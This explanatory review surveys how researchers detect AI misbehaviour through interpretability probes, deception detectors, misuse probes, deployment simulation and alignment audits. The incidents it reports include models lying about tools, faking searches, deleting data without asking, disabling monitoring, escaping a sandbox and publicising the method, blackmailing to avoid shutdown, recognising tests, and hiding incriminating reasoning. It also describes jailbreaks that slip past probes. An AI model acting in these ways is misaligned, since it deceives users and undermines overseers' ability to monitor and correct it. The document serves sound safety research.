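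A later study, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), got better steering results from autoencoders by using a supervised method to select and label features. The results were close to those of LoRA, so the autoencoders evidently contained useful features that had not been found in AxBench. But this approach gives up part of the appeal of autoencoders, which were meant to discover concepts without labelled data, and LoRA itself had scored well below a simple prompt.

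Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that might favour autoencoders. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and made them harder by reducing the training data, unbalancing the classes or corrupting the labels. They chose methods on validation data, as a practitioner would, then checked whether adding autoencoders to the options improved the result on the test data. Choosing on the test data would have given an advantage to whichever method had the most versions.

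Under normal conditions, the practitioner would have chosen an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would have been slightly worse than without autoencoders. Autoencoders also performed less well when the inputs changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but this dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the phrase into French.

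The same study shows how easily a weak baseline can make a method look successful. Autoencoders beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token of a text. This rose to 19.6% when only the autoencoders could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too.

Google DeepMind changed its research priorities because of results like these. In 2025, its interpretability team was among the groups putting the most work into autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible. They tested this on recognising harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others, expecting autoencoders to do well because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick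 up irrelevant patterns.

Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalized better, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was information lost in reconstruction. Probes trained on the reconstructed activations were only 0.002 worse than probes trained on the originals when the test data resembled the training data, but 0.048 worse on the new data.

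As a result, the team put less effort into autoencoders and advised others to spend less time improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Smith and colleagues did not call autoencoders useless, and one feature exposed a flaw in their data. It seemed to separate harmful from harmless requests, but it responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this flaw probably also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoders contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their datasets with ordinary probes.

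### How probe accuracy can mislead

A linear probe is much simpler than an autoencoder. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property, and fit a weight for each number in the vector. The probe's estimate that the property is present is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))),

where *w* holds the weights and *b* shifts the threshold. High accuracy on unseen examples shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the probe has found the intended property.

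John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for one version of this problem in 2019. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech from a model's activations. A sufficiently flexible probe might simply memorise which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These control tasks have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. They defined

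selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In an invented example, a complex probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, while a simple one scores 94% and 65%. The complex probe is slightly more accurate, but the simple one's result is better evidence about the model because its selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 29 points rather than 5. Comparing selectivity as well as accuracy can change conclusions. Hewitt and Liang found that probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model, were slightly more accurate at identifying parts of speech than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

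Control tasks detect when a probe has memorised, but not when it has learned a real but unintended pattern, such as question marks instead of harmful intent. Learning unintended patterns has been the bigger problem for deception probes.

### Deception probes in new settings

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probes in 2025, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained the probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probes on cases where a model deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading. This is a harder test than most probes face. In one of their methods, they ask the model whether its last response was deceptive, fill in "No" as the answer and read the activations there. The original study reported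 nearly perfect results for this method, according to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026).

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, re-tested three other probes from that study, along with several from other groups. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. A probe could then score well by recognising the flat-earther prompt without telling true answers from false ones. To rule this out, the researchers put the true and the false answer after the same flat-earther prompt.

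They also built tests in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one, examples in the prompt made a wrong answer more likely than the right one. In another, the model had to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", broke this instruction, while the wrong one, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and values below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rate false answers as more truthful.

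| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Wrong answer more likely | Wrong answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
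| True and false replies to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Such statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Accuracy on the easier test, which used different prompts, was a poor way to choose between probes. Six earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on it, but the rank correlation with their scores on the same-prompt test was only 0.2. The DolusChat probe scored almost exactly the same on both, but it was nearly always wrong in the square-brackets test. It seems to have learned to detect compliance with instructions, which usually goes with honesty.

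Defenders of the Goldowsky-Dill probes could fairly object that a model playing a flat-earther isn't deceiving anyone, so a probe meant to detect an intention to mislead may be working correctly if it doesn't flag role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, because users see the same false claim either way. The objection is weaker against the square-brackets test, since the model isn't playing a character.

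The last probe in the table is the researchers' own, and they designed its training data to remove the patterns that the last two columns test for, so its perfect scores there are unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the flat-earther test is better evidence that such training helps. But a probe can pass the known checks and still be unreliable, just as an image defence showed none of the known warning signs and was still insecure. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the researchers' tests for misleading patterns but only 0.171 on the flat-earther test.

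Probe accuracy also varies with the kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. At the deeper of two layers, a linear probe scored 0.84 when the model pretended to be something else, such as a human. It scored 0.56 when the model hid what it knew about a user's gender, and 0.13 when the model denied knowing how to do something dangerous, which means it rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies 87% of the time. The method that asks the model whether its last response was deceptive averaged 0.41 across the four tasks and two layers, although the original study had found it nearly perfect.

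Probes trained separately on each task scored between 0.82 and 1.00 at the deeper layer, so the information was there in every case. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found the same pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but those trained on other kinds missed sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each.

Training probes on more kinds of lies helps if researchers can think of them in advance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single general probe improves AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improves it by 0.108. The paper also found that the wording of the instructions used in training accounted for 70.6% of the variation in how well probes worked. But a developer can't choose the best probe in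 advance for a new model's first attempt at an unfamiliar type of deception.

### Long prompts and production traffic

Misuse is easier to probe for, because developers know roughly what they are looking for and can collect many examples. The probes also add little computation, since the model has already computed the activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and how the findings informed the probes DeepMind now runs in Gemini.

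They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request hidden among large amounts of ordinary code. The table shows how often each detector missed attacks or flagged harmless prompts. The new jailbreaks are attacks that Gemini rewrote as part of a story.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New jailbreaks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
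|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked in a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The first probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens, so a long stretch of ordinary text can outweigh a short attack. Suppose it scores each attack token 5 and each ordinary token −1, and raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A hundred attack tokens alone average 5, but adding 900,000 ordinary tokens brings the average to almost exactly −1, and the probe misses the attack.

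Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of being flagged. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise, the fourth row of the table, which takes a weighted average of the scores within each ten-token window and then uses the highest average.

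This redesigned probe's laboratory result held up best. The probe missed 8.6% of short attacks and did no worse on long attacks or known jailbreaks, though the researchers picked it after seeing these results, so the figures may be slightly too favorable. It missed 42.5% of attacks written to avoid detection and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns. The earlier AUROC of 0.999 for detecting harmful requests didn't reveal such failures. The two results are not directly comparable, because the earlier study covered a different model and a wider range of harms, and AUROC doesn't depend on a fixed alarm threshold. But a developer who saw only the 0.999 would have been far too optimistic about how an averaged linear probe would perform in production.

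Anthropic researchers have also developed probes to detect misuse, and Kramár and colleagues cite two Anthropic studies as evidence that this approach is promising and economical. The moving average in the second row comes from the first study. In Google DeepMind's test, it handled long attacks well but flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. Google DeepMind trained this version on its own data, so the result tests Anthropic's technique, not the probes Anthropic uses.

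A probe with known weaknesses can still be useful as part of a system. The redesigned probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. When it decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Deployment hasn't provided a clean test of these figures. The false-alarm rates come partly from real user traffic with personal details removed, which makes them fairly realistic. The attacks come from security experts and Gemini. A developer can count the real attacks that a probe catches but can't easily count those it misses, because nobody has labelled them.

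### A feature that rose before misbehaviour

The most hopeful result for reading models' internals comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active in such models, including one that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made a model misbehave more, and suppressing it made the model misbehave less.

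The feature could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes it predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before OpenAI's behavioural test had detected any. Researchers want this kind of early warning from an internal indicator because behavioural tests can miss a tendency that is still rare. A change in a feature may already be measurable at that point, so a developer could stop the training early.

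Other researchers have replicated the feature's causal role. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return misaligned models almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, which suggests that the bad training draws on something already in the model.

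These replications don't show that the feature gives early warning, because a feature can cause misbehaviour without rising first. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists as future work an experiment that would track internal measures and behaviour together throughout harmful training, and compare them with the same measures during harmless training. The comparison matters because OpenAI said only that the feature "sometimes" rises first, which leaves open how often it fails to rise before misalignment appears and how often it rises when no misalignment follows. A developer would need both rates before stopping an expensive training run because of one feature.

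## Forecasts of misbehaviour made by simulating deployment

Even with a reliable warning sign inside a model, its developer wouldn't know how often users would run into the misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast that rate for OpenAI's models and checked the forecasts against real ChatGPT conversations. This is the most direct test of an alignment indicator so far, because it measures what the models did with real users.

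Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a set-up meant to match the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
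4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix a grading prompt for each kind. A language model grades the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders mark real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Simulating deployment doesn't require researchers to guess which prompts will cause trouble, and unlike a benchmark score, the result directly estimates how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. But the new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation leaves out how users would respond to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

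### The test on GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. Each forecast required conversations with an earlier model, so the researchers could make forecasts for only three of the four. They left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

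The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven involve content that OpenAI's policies restrict, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. GPT-5 graded every reply, real or simulated.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they could not have adjusted the forecasts to fit. Still, the main results don't come from forecasts made before release.

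Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two cheaper methods. One assumes that every rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's benchmark of challenging prompts, which consists of real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. To turn its scores into rates, they fitted

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

for each category, where *x* is the share of benchmark prompts a model fails and *q* is its real rate of misbehaviour. Each fit had only three earlier models to go on, and the benchmark covers only nine of the 20 categories.

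### Better than the benchmark

A developer about to release a model first wants to know whether each kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The simulation and the benchmark each predicted this for nine categories of misbehaviour across three releases, or 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92%) and the benchmark 7 times (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the benchmark 16.

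Three of the benchmark's six misses on the large changes concerned extremism. None of the models had failed any of those prompts, so the benchmark couldn't indicate whether the real rate would rise or fall. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7, a much smaller lead. But staying at zero while real rates change is a real weakness in a benchmark, and extremism wasn't the only example. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 failed none. The real rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies, while the benchmark's forecast was 0.7.

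The simulation's estimates of the rates themselves also seem good at first. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would have been about 7 or 15.

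### Little better than the previous rate

Some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a high correlation is easy to get. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 between the simulation's forecasts and the real rates. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast gives 0.87. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. The table shows some of the rates, per 100,000 replies.

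| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what the model's reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
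| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple and that needless requests for confirmation would become much rarer. It wrongly predicted a large fall in made-up facts, which became more common.

For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast *p* against the *K* cases that the graders found in *N* real replies:

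−(*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)) / *N*.

The simulation beat the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher, which is worse (*p* = 0.66). The study therefore doesn't support the researchers' main hypothesis that simulation is more accurate.

This result depends heavily on a few categories, because the formula gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The simulation lost about as much on made-up facts as it gained on lying about tools, and it would have come out ahead if made-up facts were excluded. The researchers had also mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74, and correcting it to 267.7 removed a small overall lead for the simulation. The study therefore doesn't show whether the simulation predicts better than the previous rate.

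Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which GPT-5.4's real rate differed from GPT-5.2's by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of them, the simulation was closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than a forecast of no change was. These 11 categories matter most for a release decision, but choosing them this way favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly wherever the rate changed a lot. A developer also can't know before release which categories these will be, but can see where the simulated rate differs from GPT-5.2's real rate. In the published figures, those two rates differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the simulation was closer in only four of them.

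Some of the forecasting error comes from biases in the simulation, which make a rate seem to change when it hasn't. Comparing a simulation of the old model with a simulation of the new one cancels some of this bias. The researchers did this to forecast whether rates would rise or fall, which may be why those forecasts were more convincing.

The simulation's rates were closer to the outcomes than the benchmark's in six of nine categories (*p* = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the benchmark forecasts after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release were closer than the benchmark in seven of nine categories and closer than the previous rate in 11 of 20, but neither difference was statistically significant.

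### The calculator-hacking error

Calculator hacking is both the method's most encouraging result and its worst miss. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT over the period. When the researchers later simulated that release, their automated audit found the behaviour, so it would have warned OpenAI in advance. However, catching one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many others an audit would catch.

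For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out where such errors come from, the researchers ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages that users had sent to GPT-5.4 itself. Comparing the simulations with the real rate splits the error in two:

forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate).

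The first factor, prompt error, arises because people ask GPT-5.4 different things than they asked GPT-5.2. The second, environment error, arises because the simulated product differs from the real one. The two errors can partly cancel out.

With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences in prompts can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, so the environment accounts for at least a factor of 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed this.

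That is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can make a simulation more realistic but can't know what users will ask next month. Prompt error may also shrink if developers use only the latest conversations. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain some of that variation. A developer who saw the forecast of 1.7 would have thought calculator hacking was nearly gone, but it was about to triple.

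### Whether a model can recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. Simulated conversations should be harder to recognise as tests, because real people wrote everything up to the new reply. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each full transcript came from a test or from real use. They also searched the reasoning the model wrote before answering, both for statements that it was in an alignment test and for any discussion of how someone might grade or monitor it.

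| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for gaming a task's scoring | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
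| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Two other sets of capability tests gave similar results in the first column, so the range for traditional tests was 98.9% to 100%. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

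The first column shows that a model can easily recognise traditional tests when asked. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about being tested while it worked. Nearly all the AIME transcripts looked like tests, but the model reasoned about grading in only 1.46% of them. The alignment tests are more worrying because their rates are high in the last column too. The monitors also judged that thoughts about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations.

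These rates are for one model, and later models differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 reasoned about grading more than GPT-5.5 did on a set of tests, especially those with impossible coding tasks, but did so very little in simulated deployment. The AI publication Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. If that trend continues, realistic conversations will become more valuable as evidence, provided that models still can't tell them from real use.

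### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't repeat the study because OpenAI's conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 between older ChatGPT models and people who used them for free and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with OpenAI's private figures.

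Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still useful. Their correlation with real rates was 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Within each category, they ranked the five models in roughly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.57. They also predicted GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate. In the main paper, which used three models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also ranked models from several companies in much the same order as Petri, the automated audit.

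Forecasts were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have completed work, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of that ratio, since nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11. The result is still a strong reason not to use old chat data to forecast how agents will behave. WildChat's conversations contain little of the tool use and long-running work in which agents fail, and about two-thirds of those sampled have two user messages or fewer.

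Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The main paper gives 2.5 and 3.1 for the same comparison. Sheahan and Carroll attribute small differences between the two publications to the additional models in their analysis. In both, hiding the reasoning increased the average error only modestly. But without the reasoning, a grader can't easily tell that a model is hiding its doubts, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled in Sheahan and Carroll's test.

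### Coding agents and later releases

Simulating a coding agent is harder than simulating a chat, because the agent runs commands, edits files and contacts other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

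The researchers tested how realistic the simulation was on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra help, and 49.5% when it had all the help the researchers provided, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer judge chose the simulated ending 42% of the time.

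OpenAI has continued to publish simulations, but has reported few checks of whether they came true. In GPT-5.5's April 2026 system card, OpenAI gave estimates for ChatGPT and warned that they were probably biased. By July, according to OpenAI, the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison between those estimates and GPT-5.5's real rates. The company later reported simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misalignment. This tests the simulated environment, but not whether a forecast for a new model comes true. OpenAI says it will prioritise checking its forecasts for future releases.

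The method had one partial success with coding agents. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. However, some of the simulated sessions began with work by an early version of Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on an older model's data. The later simulation of GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many flags as Sol's. If similar monitoring of real use confirms that fall, it will be better evidence for the method than another match on a rate that barely changes.

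### What the comparison can't detect

OpenAI made the forecasts, ran the graders and decided what counted as misbehaviour. No outside group appears to have replicated the main result, and only a developer with its own private traffic could do so fully. In the study's favour, the researchers registered their hypotheses, reported that the main one had failed and published corrections that made their method look worse.

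Using the same grader before and after release is a deeper problem, because the comparison can't reveal the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model lies in 200 of every 100,000 replies, in both simulated and real conversations, and the grader misses half the lies. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 100 per 100,000, half the true rate. False alarms have a similar effect, but make both figures too high. OpenAI says that its grader for made-up facts is relatively imprecise, and that category had a large influence on the comparison with the previous rate.

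People's judgements can provide a separate check. The GPT-5.5 system card reports that OpenAI's monitor for coding agents caught 97.6% when run ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as seriously misaligned. On 63 borderline transcripts, it caught 69%. OpenAI then imitated an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by removing each category's description in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half as serious, the level that people mainly review.

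The graders may also become less accurate as models change. For its coding simulations, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly by its written reasoning, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra's lower number of flags could therefore reflect better behaviour, less revealing reasoning or both. OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest better behaviour. But METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol that a sharp drop in observed misbehaviour could make it more worried, because models may have learned to evade detection. METR added that checking this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

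According to OpenAI, the simulations in its experiments couldn't detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so a forecast of zero wouldn't mean that a widely used model was safe. Researchers could oversample risky conversations and correct for it, but this helps only if past conversations include situations that would trigger a rare failure. Researchers also can't use old conversations to predict what a model will do with a tool its predecessor never had, so OpenAI uses simulation alongside red-teaming and other targeted tests.

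## Alignment audit scores and the incidents of summer 2026

Developers can't use simulated deployment to predict how a model will behave in situations that users have rarely created. For those, they mostly rely on automated audits, in which one AI model sets up difficult situations for another. Audit scores improved a lot during 2025. In July and August 2026, Anthropic and AISI disclosed that several models, including one with some of the best scores, had attacked real computer systems during security tests. These incidents are a rare chance to compare audit scores with serious misbehaviour outside a simulation.

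### How an audit produces a score

Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, starting with about 1,450 scenario descriptions, most of them written by people. An investigator model built a scenario from a description. It wrote the target model's instructions, played the users, and either made up the results of the target's tool calls or gave the target a real but isolated computer. If an approach didn't work, the investigator could rewind the conversation. It could also insert replies the target hadn't written, to see whether the target would continue in the same way.

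A judge model, Mythos 5's predecessor Mythos Preview, then read the transcript and scored it from 1 to 10 on several dozen traits, such as deception and flattery. (Anthropic's first Petri results used a scale from 0 to 1.) Two investigators, one of them Mythos 5 itself, each worked through the whole list, which gave about 2,900 sessions per model. Anthropic published the average for each trait. The two investigators' results were generally similar.

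Petri is the public version of this audit, and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains it. For the Mythos 5 release, AISI and Meridian Labs ran Petri with 173 scenarios, two investigators and three judges from different companies. Petri simulates every user and tool, which makes realistic scenarios harder to build.

Averaging makes the score weak at detecting rare problems. The judge scores nearly every transcript on every trait, so a conversation about personal finance counts towards the score for political propaganda. Suppose 15 of the 1,450 scenarios set an impossible task, and a new model scores 9 on those where the old model scored 2. The average rises by only 15/1,450 × 7, or about 0.07. If none of the scenarios sets such a task, the average doesn't change.

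The margin of error can also look smaller than it is. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes 1,500 Petri audits per model, 100 for each of 15 kinds of failure, and warns that these are not independent, because scores cluster by kind of failure. With *m* audits of each kind and a correlation *ρ* between them, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If *m* is 100 and *ρ* is only 0.05, the variance is about six times larger and the margin of error 2.4 times wider.

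### What researchers concluded from falling scores

In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike called automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. Early in 2025 he had worried that more reinforcement learning was producing models that lied and cheated. The audit scores helped change his mind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5.

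Leike concluded that developers could manage these problems while scaling up reinforcement learning, and that simple interventions worked very well. For example, Anthropic made training data to stop agents from doing harm in pursuit of a goal, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of this behaviour was essentially zero. He also considered whether models seemed better behaved only because they had got better at recognising tests. Anthropic had removed a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and better behaved. This suggested to him that test awareness played a fairly minor part.

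Anthropic used the scores to guide its training, which risks over-optimising for them. The company states in its system cards that, with marked exceptions, its alignment tests don't share prompts or tools with training. This keeps models from being trained directly on the audit, but researchers can still favour training methods that happen to suit the audit's scenarios.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was less hopeful in a November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considered current models fairly well aligned but argued that the hard parts had not yet come up, because people could still check most of what models did and developers had done little training on very long tasks in which gaining power would help a model succeed. Leike agrees that nobody has solved alignment for systems people can't understand. He proposes building a model that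 is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest. The plan works only if people can tell whether a model is trustworthy, so the validity of audit scores matters a great deal.

In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on almost every measure, and also as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. The expected harm from a model is roughly

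number of tasks × chance of serious misbehaviour per task × harm each time.

If better training halves the chance that a model fails on a given task, but people give it twice as many tasks and each failure does three times the damage, expected harm triples. An audit score is mainly evidence about the chance of failure per task.

Before employees started using an early version of Mythos Preview in February, Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review, which it considered successful. It later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one, a simulated user told the model to escape from a locked-down computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another, an employee asked the model to stop one evaluation and it shut down everyone's. Anthropic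 wrote that its audits hadn't given a clear sense of how serious the problem could be because they imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly. Before auditing Mythos 5, it tried to fix this weakness by widening the audit and adding targeted tests.

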